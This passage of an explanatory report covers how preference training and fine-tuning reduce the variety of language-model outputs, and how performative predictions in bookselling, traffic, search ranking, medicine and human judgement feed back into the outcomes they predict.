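and the other reply gets π_ref(y′) × (1 − p)^(1/β) by the same steps. If the reference model gives both replies the same probability, the new model's probability for the majority's choice depends only on p and β:

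| Raters who prefer the reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. Even though this model samples its answers, the results in the last column are nearly as extreme as those of the hiring cut-off, which turned 49% into 0% and 51% into 100%.

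The reference probabilities can offset the effect. If the reference model produces the preferred reply a million times less often than the other, an 80% preference at β = 0.1 only makes the two about equally likely. The formula assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches its optimum. A real training run may stop well short of that point.

Whether this kind of amplification is bad depends on why the raters disagree. If some of them misread a factual question, amplifying the majority's answer removes errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably noise. But if raters are split between two synonyms, or between two political views, the minority's choice isn't a mistake, and the trained model almost stops producing it.

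Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because one number has to do two jobs. The penalty keeps the new model close to the reference, and it also rewards spreading probability over many replies. They give the second job its own weight, α, which changes the solution to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When α = 1, the raters' preferences keep their original proportions. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, values of α between β and 1 gave the best results, because quality began to fall when α was high.

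*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. An older analysis, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), shows that without any penalty, the best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. The two diagnoses are compatible. A smaller β, the penalty's weight, gives a sharper distribution, so dropping the penalty would make the problem worse, but keeping it at its usual strength doesn't solve it either.

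### Possible but very rare

Some researchers have concluded from the same formula that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, then so does the best solution, and infers that the model can't collapse onto a few actions. The proof is correct, because an exponential is never zero and so no reward can remove a reply completely.

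The conclusion about collapse doesn't follow, though, because a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. In the 80% case with β = 0.1, the minority's reply has a probability of about one in a million. Someone who asked the question 50 times would have a 0.005% chance of seeing it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) add in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that one reply can dominate another even when their rewards are equal. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both replies and cancels out, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model favours one correct solution over another by 99 to 1, and both earn the same reward, the trained model will too, so training neither amplifies nor corrects the imbalance.

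GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis also casts doubt on a common explanation for the collapse, which is based on the fact that KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the version used in RLHF, reverse KL, lets a model concentrate on one group of good answers and ignore others, while forward KL pushes it to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that at common settings the best solution under either version is already concentrated, so an algorithm that finds that solution will still collapse. They propose changing the rewards instead, by giving good replies that are rare in the reference model a bonus that makes them as probable as good replies that are common there. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without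 lowering quality.

Users can't change the rewards, but they can often raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time. If it acted on whole replies, a high enough temperature would in principle undo the exponent 1/β. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.4 for a model trained with DPO, its stories about a doctor became more varied, but some broke down into strings of non-words.

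Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why by how models distribute probability over the next token. A few valid tokens get most of it, and the rest is spread over a long tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature moves probability into the whole tail, including the invalid tokens. Cutting off the tail at some rank doesn't separate the two, because valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. A cut-off therefore removes some valid tokens at each step, and these losses compound over a long text. If it kept 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid texts would still be reachable.

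### Raters who favour the familiar

In the formula of Slocum and colleagues, training exaggerates the preferences of the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it also exaggerates the frequencies of the pretraining text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a typical reply will get a higher score than an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward, apart from a noise term, as

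r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and π_ref(y) is its probability under a base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. This α is unrelated to the one above. It measures how much raters reward typicality.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither result is plausibly due to chance. However, two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness. If typical replies are often clearer, part of the estimate reflects real quality.

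Putting this reward into the general solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any typicality bias raises the exponent on π_ref above 1, which widens the gaps in probability between common and rare replies. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If two jokes were equally good but one was twice as probable as the other in the base model, it would become about 100 times as probable after training. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. Still, it shows how a bias too weak to matter when one reply is clearly better can decide between equally good replies, as many jokes and stories are.

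Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but that its most typical answer to a request for five is a varied list resembling what it learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. Ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method raised a measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

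Much of verbalized sampling's gain over ordinary prompts could come from asking for many answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt had a coverage score of 93%, against 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the scores were 92% and 89%.

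### Which stage loses the variety

The formulas suggest that variety disappears during preference training, and some experiments support this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data.

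The study used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. One line, Think, learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models. Another, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of examples. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

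Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Their main measure of variety is the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
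|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, probably because two teacher models supplied all the examples. DPO then had little left to remove. Instruct regained some variety when it trained on the broader examples, then lost much of it again in DPO. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a model that had already lost most of its variety, but it shows that supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's variety as much as preference training can.

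The data can also cause a particular cliché. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno of one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. They traced it to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining.

Chatbots receive each request inside a template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers also make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures.

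Some of the lost variety was only variety in wrong answers. A base model that gets a sum wrong in many ways will look more diverse than a better model that gets it right. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss came from removing errors.

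The loss of variety is harder to judge in creative writing, which has no wrong answers to remove. The final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety in stories, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more similar in meaning, so counting distinct words and phrases would have shown an increase in variety.

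### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is correct, so developers can reward correct answers without asking raters. Some researchers suspect that this training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve after pretraining.

The main evidence comes from giving models several attempts at each problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training often raises the success rate on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With 16 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. If, after training, it always solves six and never solves the other four, its single-attempt score doubles to 60%, but its score with 16 attempts falls from nearly 100% to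 60%.

Results for Olmo 3 on school mathematics fit the idea that training mostly improves reliability. The base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final Think model on 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. RL-Zero's high variety is weaker evidence than it looks, because its versions were right on 49% to 61% of single attempts, close to the base model's rate. Training had therefore done little sharpening on this task that could have reduced variety.

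In theory, rewarding correctness needn't reduce the variety of correct answers. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, the ideal solution with a KL penalty makes correct answers more probable as a group and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The chance of at least one correct answer would then rise for any number of attempts. When it falls, training must have departed from that ideal, for example through limited sampling or a missing penalty. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning. Without it, the objective scores a model that keeps one correct method as highly as a model that keeps several.

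*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reinforcement learning can shift a model toward good answers without disturbing its other knowledge, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls probability away from old knowledge to cover new examples. This argument concerns skills on other tasks, not the variety of answers to one request. The evidence on those skills also conflicts, since Li and colleagues report that models trained on checkable rewards often lose skills they had before.

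The claim that training "only sharpens" a model also rules out less than it seems to. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so every correct proof is in a sense already among its possible outputs. Making a one-in-a-trillion answer common counts as sharpening, but it gives users an answer they would almost never have seen before. The practical limit is that training can reward a good answer only if the model produces one during training. Tests with 16 attempts can't show where that limit lies.

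### The "Artificial Hivemind"

If many developers use similar methods and data, their models might also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. They selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

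One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. A two-dimensional plot of their 1,250 answers appeared to show two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

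Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-evaluated the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected new metaphors from 15 more recent models and re-examined 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. The two clusters turned out to be an effect of the two-dimensional plot. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and three clustering methods applied to the full data all found more than two clusters. One version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious, describing two visually prominent regions in the plot.

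The corrected results are hardly more diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 90% of the original answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In the new answers, the shares were 81% and 14%. The river still dominates, followed by a long list of rare metaphors, many of which come from a few models that offered several at once. Among new answers that used only one metaphor, 85% used the river. Time was also an unusually favourable example because, of the twelve topics in the new experiment, it produced the least variety within each model.

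Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (between 0.1 and 0.2). Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar than that, because they share a topic, a language and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method decided which ideas were different.

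A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But there is still an effect, since 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method intended to increase variety, 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may make the convergence look smaller than it is, because it consists of answers written by models. If all models share a style that people don't, that style raises the baseline.

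Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river is an ancient metaphor, so without human answers, it's unclear whether a model that constantly makes the comparison does so more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and didn't use them. The experiments also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they can't show whether that training caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear.

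The two papers also differ over the remedy. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, Jiang and colleagues call for solutions in training because the new sampling method had left most of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method had never been shown to increase variety, and that different prompts do better. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of variety across the models. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly, many more answers couldn't be classified, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were any good.

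### Measuring variety against people

A human baseline is easier to get for survey questions, where thousands of people have chosen from the same fixed answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people using the collision ratio. This is the chance that two model answers to one prompt match, divided by the same chance for the target population. If C(p) is the sum of the squared shares of the answers among people, and C(q) is the same sum for the model, then

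R = C(q) / C(p)

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the people it represents.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375. Here are three models they might be compared with:

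| | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes | Chance of a match | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.375 | |
| Narrow model | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| Even model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Reversed model | 10% | 15% | 20% | 55% | 0.375 | 1 |

The last model has a perfect score even though its answers are the reverse of public opinion, because the ratio measures how concentrated the answers are, regardless of which answers they are.

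Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large social surveys. They asked each model to answer survey questions as a member of a described demographic group, then compared its probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. Three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means less variety than people show. The fourth started close to 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of pairs of programs, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

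They then fine-tuned the models on real answers from people. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios of all four models toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. Small amounts of data could move the ratio away from 1, however. For the model that had started close to 1, it rose as high as 2.2 on one survey before coming back down.

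Their theory explains why the error can go either way. Imagine training the same model many times on different samples of data. If b is the average error in its probabilities, the average gap between the model's chance of a match and the target's is

variance between training runs + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward mode collapse. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and it can outweigh the others. The paper also proves that the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that learns the target distribution well enough must also match its variety. But this bound is loose. In the survey example, a divergence of 0.01 would still allow a collision ratio from 0.73 to 1.27.

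This fits with the large losses of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuning tends to reproduce the variety of its examples. The Think models learned from two other AI models, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from thousands of people. More data doesn't help in the same way with preference training. If 80% of raters prefer one reply, a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise, and training with β = 0.1 still raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power.

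## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about what people will do can change the outcome, because people can react to it, whereas labeling a photograph of a cook doesn't change who is in it. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A navigation app's prediction of a clear road is self-defeating when it sends drivers onto the road and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, calls both kinds of prediction performative and extends the theory of machine learning to cover them.

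Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a party's vote share depends on the share a pollster forecasts. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some point. The pollster could publish that figure and be right, though people might have voted differently without it.

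### One prediction for everyone

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues maps each model to a data distribution. A model is represented by θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once that model is in use. Standard theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. In this framework it can change with θ, but a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before it.

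In the simplest case, the model predicts the same number θ for everyone, and the average outcome is μ + εθ. Here μ is the average outcome without any influence from the prediction, and ε is the strength and direction of that influence. Suppose a bookshop would sell 10 copies of a novel a week without promoting it. The shop gives the book more display space when it expects to sell more copies, and each expected copy adds half a copy to sales. Then μ = 10 and ε = 0.5. Or suppose a road would have an average delay of 10 minutes without any predictions, and each minute of delay that an app predicts keeps enough drivers away to shorten the actual delay by half a minute. Then μ = 10 and ε = −0.5.

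If training minimises the squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the data. A developer who retrains on the latest data each time therefore gets

θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

| Round | Bookshop: predicted | Bookshop: actual | Road: predicted | Road: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 6.25 | 6.9 |
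| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

This has the same form as the photo-tagging equation, with ε as the loop gain, so the predictions settle at μ/(1 − ε). Here the gain can also be negative. Compared with having no model, the feedback doubles the novel's sales and cuts the road delay by a third.

By the end, both models are exactly right on average. A test on fresh data shows no error, even though the bookshop's model has doubled what it was supposed to predict. To discover that, the bookshop needs an estimate of the original 10, which it could get by not promoting the novel in some of its branches. The app's developer has a harder job, because hiding the prediction from a few drivers wouldn't reveal the original delay. Those drivers would still share the road with everyone who sees it.

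### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, repeated retraining converges on a single model. The first assumption is about the world, and the other two are about the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise.

- Sensitivity: a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far, to turn one into the other.
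- Smoothness: the slope of the loss, which tells training how to adjust the model, doesn't change abruptly. It changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the model.
- Strong convexity: plotted against the model's parameters, the loss is a bowl that curves upward by at least γ everywhere. Each dataset then has exactly one best model.

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. The bookshop and road examples use squared error, for which β equals γ, so retraining converges whenever the influence is between −1 and 1.

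The theorem depends only on the size of the influence, not its direction, so it applies equally to the bookshop and the road. It also sets no practical limit on how far the final model can be from the baseline. With an influence of 0.9, retraining is guaranteed to converge, but to 100 copies a week instead of 10.

Outside the limit, retraining can fail because the predictions keep growing or because they alternate between two values. With an influence of 1.5, the bookshop's predictions run 10, 25, 47.5 and keep rising until the shop runs out of customers. If each minute of predicted delay removes a full minute of actual delay, the app's prediction of 10 minutes clears the road. The app then predicts no delay, the 10-minute delay returns, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no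 prediction can be right and retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

They also show that convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, retraining can jump between the two most extreme models however weak the feedback is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed outside these conditions. Retraining may still converge there, but the theorem doesn't cover most of the models in this report's earlier examples, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters.

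One remedy is to keep older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. On the alternating road, for example, the app's data after the first round show an average delay of 10 minutes before its release and no delay afterwards. If the app weights the two periods equally, it predicts 5 minutes, and the actual delay is then 5 minutes. Averaging wouldn't help the bookshop with an influence of 1.5, because its predictions err in the same direction every time.

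### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D,

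stable: θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

optimal: θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

For the bookshop and the road, the two are the same as long as the predictions don't affect how widely outcomes vary around the average. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how they can differ. Suppose an event has a 60% chance in one group of people and a 40% chance in another, and a model's predictions for the two groups must also be symmetrical around 50%. For each percentage point the model moves a prediction away from 50%, the real chance moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. The table shows the results for the first group, and those for the second mirror them.

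| Model | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any influence | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance by 5 points and still has the lowest error. Overstating the chance pushes the actual probability further from 50%, which makes events less random and easier to predict. The model isn't stable, because a developer who retrained on its data would replace its prediction of 70% with 65%. The stable model's predictions match what happens, so a developer would see nothing in its data to suggest that a different model could do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

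Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex. A developer who only retrains will then end up near the optimum. With stronger feedback, a developer who wants the lowest error has a reason to change people's behavior.

### The power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish two ways for a company to reduce its error when it replaces a current model φ with a new model θ. The new model's error is

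Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on the existing data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in error from moving the data, which the paper calls steering. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the error on existing data by 0.0044 but lowers error by 0.0067 through steering.

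How much a company can gain this way depends on how far it can change people's behavior. Hardt and colleagues define its performative power as

P = max over actions f of the average, over participants u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference. If P is small, a company can do little better than train on the data it has. In their theoretical model, a monopoly that tailors decisions to individuals has the most power, while competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

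Measuring P doesn't require defining a market or knowing the company's aims, both of which are often difficult in competition cases against online platforms. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one action the company could take is a lower limit on P.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this to measure the power of search engines without the companies' cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that could alter a search results page before it appeared. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed. The researchers analysed 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days in case people behaved differently while conscious of taking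 part.

The result that Google ranked first got 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The effect was largest in searches where Google displays a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the data. There, ads, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

These numbers are relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping comparison service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical competitor that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, with 70% of those coming when it ranks first or second. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the competitor's traffic by making small changes to the page.

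In every arrangement they tried, the top result attracted the most clicks on average. Those clicks would confirm the ranking of a search engine that learned from them, even if someone had swapped the results, so each arrangement was close to performatively stable. But Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the other results did when the extension put them there, which suggests that people also clicked it because it was more relevant.

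The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which makes a large effect more credible. Only 1.1% of the clicks came from Bing, too few for a precise estimate. The experiment also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone uses later ones. That is reasonable for occasional swaps, but if a search engine permanently ranked results badly, some people might stop trusting the top result or switch to a competitor.

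### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Search engines and shops can run such experiments cheaply, but in medicine the usual evidence for a prediction model is its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how accuracy can mislead. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, then treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors are the ones that respond to it.

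Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented survival rates:

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, everyone treated | 60% | 40% |
| Alive after six months, model in use | 60% | 25% |

The new policy causes 15 more patients to die within six months, and the model's accuracy score goes up. Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do worse, and using the model made them do even worse.

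A useful model can also appear inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they give a preventive drug to the patients the model considers most likely to have a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients will have fewer heart attacks than predicted. The AUC then falls, and a hospital that judged the model by it might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted with actual rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, using it made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 25% survived. But a developer might treat this as ordinary drift and retrain. The new model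 would predict 25%, and doctors would continue to withhold treatment. The model would then be both calibrated and performatively stable, so checking calibration would no longer reveal the continuing harm.

The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Within that setting, simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require extreme circumstances, though the simulations don't establish how often it happens in hospitals. Some existing practice has the same structure, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

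Ordinary patient records may not show whether a prediction changed the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, and the patient dies, the record shows a correct prediction whether or not treatment would have saved the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) adds that doctors can keep withholding a treatment after the original reason for doing so no longer holds. It gives the example of a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

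Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and comparing how their patients fare. This measures how using the model changes patients' outcomes, which neither the AUC nor calibration does. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other things may have changed too.

### People who learn from a biased model

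Predictions in medicine change what happens to patients, and a model can also change the people who produce its training labels. Glickman and Sharot tested this with the image network that classified 65% of face displays as "more sad" after training on the answers of people who had chosen "more sad" for 53%. They recruited 50 new participants, who judged 150 displays alone and then another 300 with the network. For each of those 300, participants gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. The measurements below use the answers participants gave before seeing the network's, so they reflect what people had learned from earlier displays rather than copying.

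| Whose answers participants saw | What they were told | "More sad" in the final block |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 61.4% |
| The network's | Another person | 55.3% |
| Other people's | AI | 54.6% |

The participants who knew they were working with the network had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone earlier, almost exactly the true rate. With the network, they averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. A separate group of 50 saw other people's answers, were told so, and showed no significant change. The other two rows come from groups of 50 whom Glickman and Sharot misled about the source of the answers. So both the network's stronger bias and the belief that an AI was answering contributed to the effect.

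Other tasks gave smaller shifts. In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. A program that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with 50 people and more practice, the overestimate reached 5 points. People therefore adopted roughly a tenth to a fifth of the program's bias, compared with about two fifths of the network's bias in the faces experiment. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally.

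Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion, in which 85% of financial managers were white men. They asked 100 people to choose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing the pictures for a second and a half at a time. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. It didn't rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

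In the faces experiment, a network trained on people's judgements exaggerated their bias and passed some of it on to other people. That is most of a feedback loop, but Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the altered judgements, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the whole loop amplifies the bias or show that the bias would keep growing. A second network might exaggerate less, because noisy labels caused most of the first network's exaggeration and the second network's labels could be more consistent.

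The experiments also measured people during or soon after contact with the model, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. One reason to think it could fade is that the first group of participants, who never saw a model's answers, said "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block but only 51.9% in later ones. People who use a biased system every day might have no such chance to recover, or they might notice its errors and trust it less. These experiments provide no evidence for either possibility, since the longest exposure to the network was 300 displays.

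## Predictive policing and data collected only where police are sent

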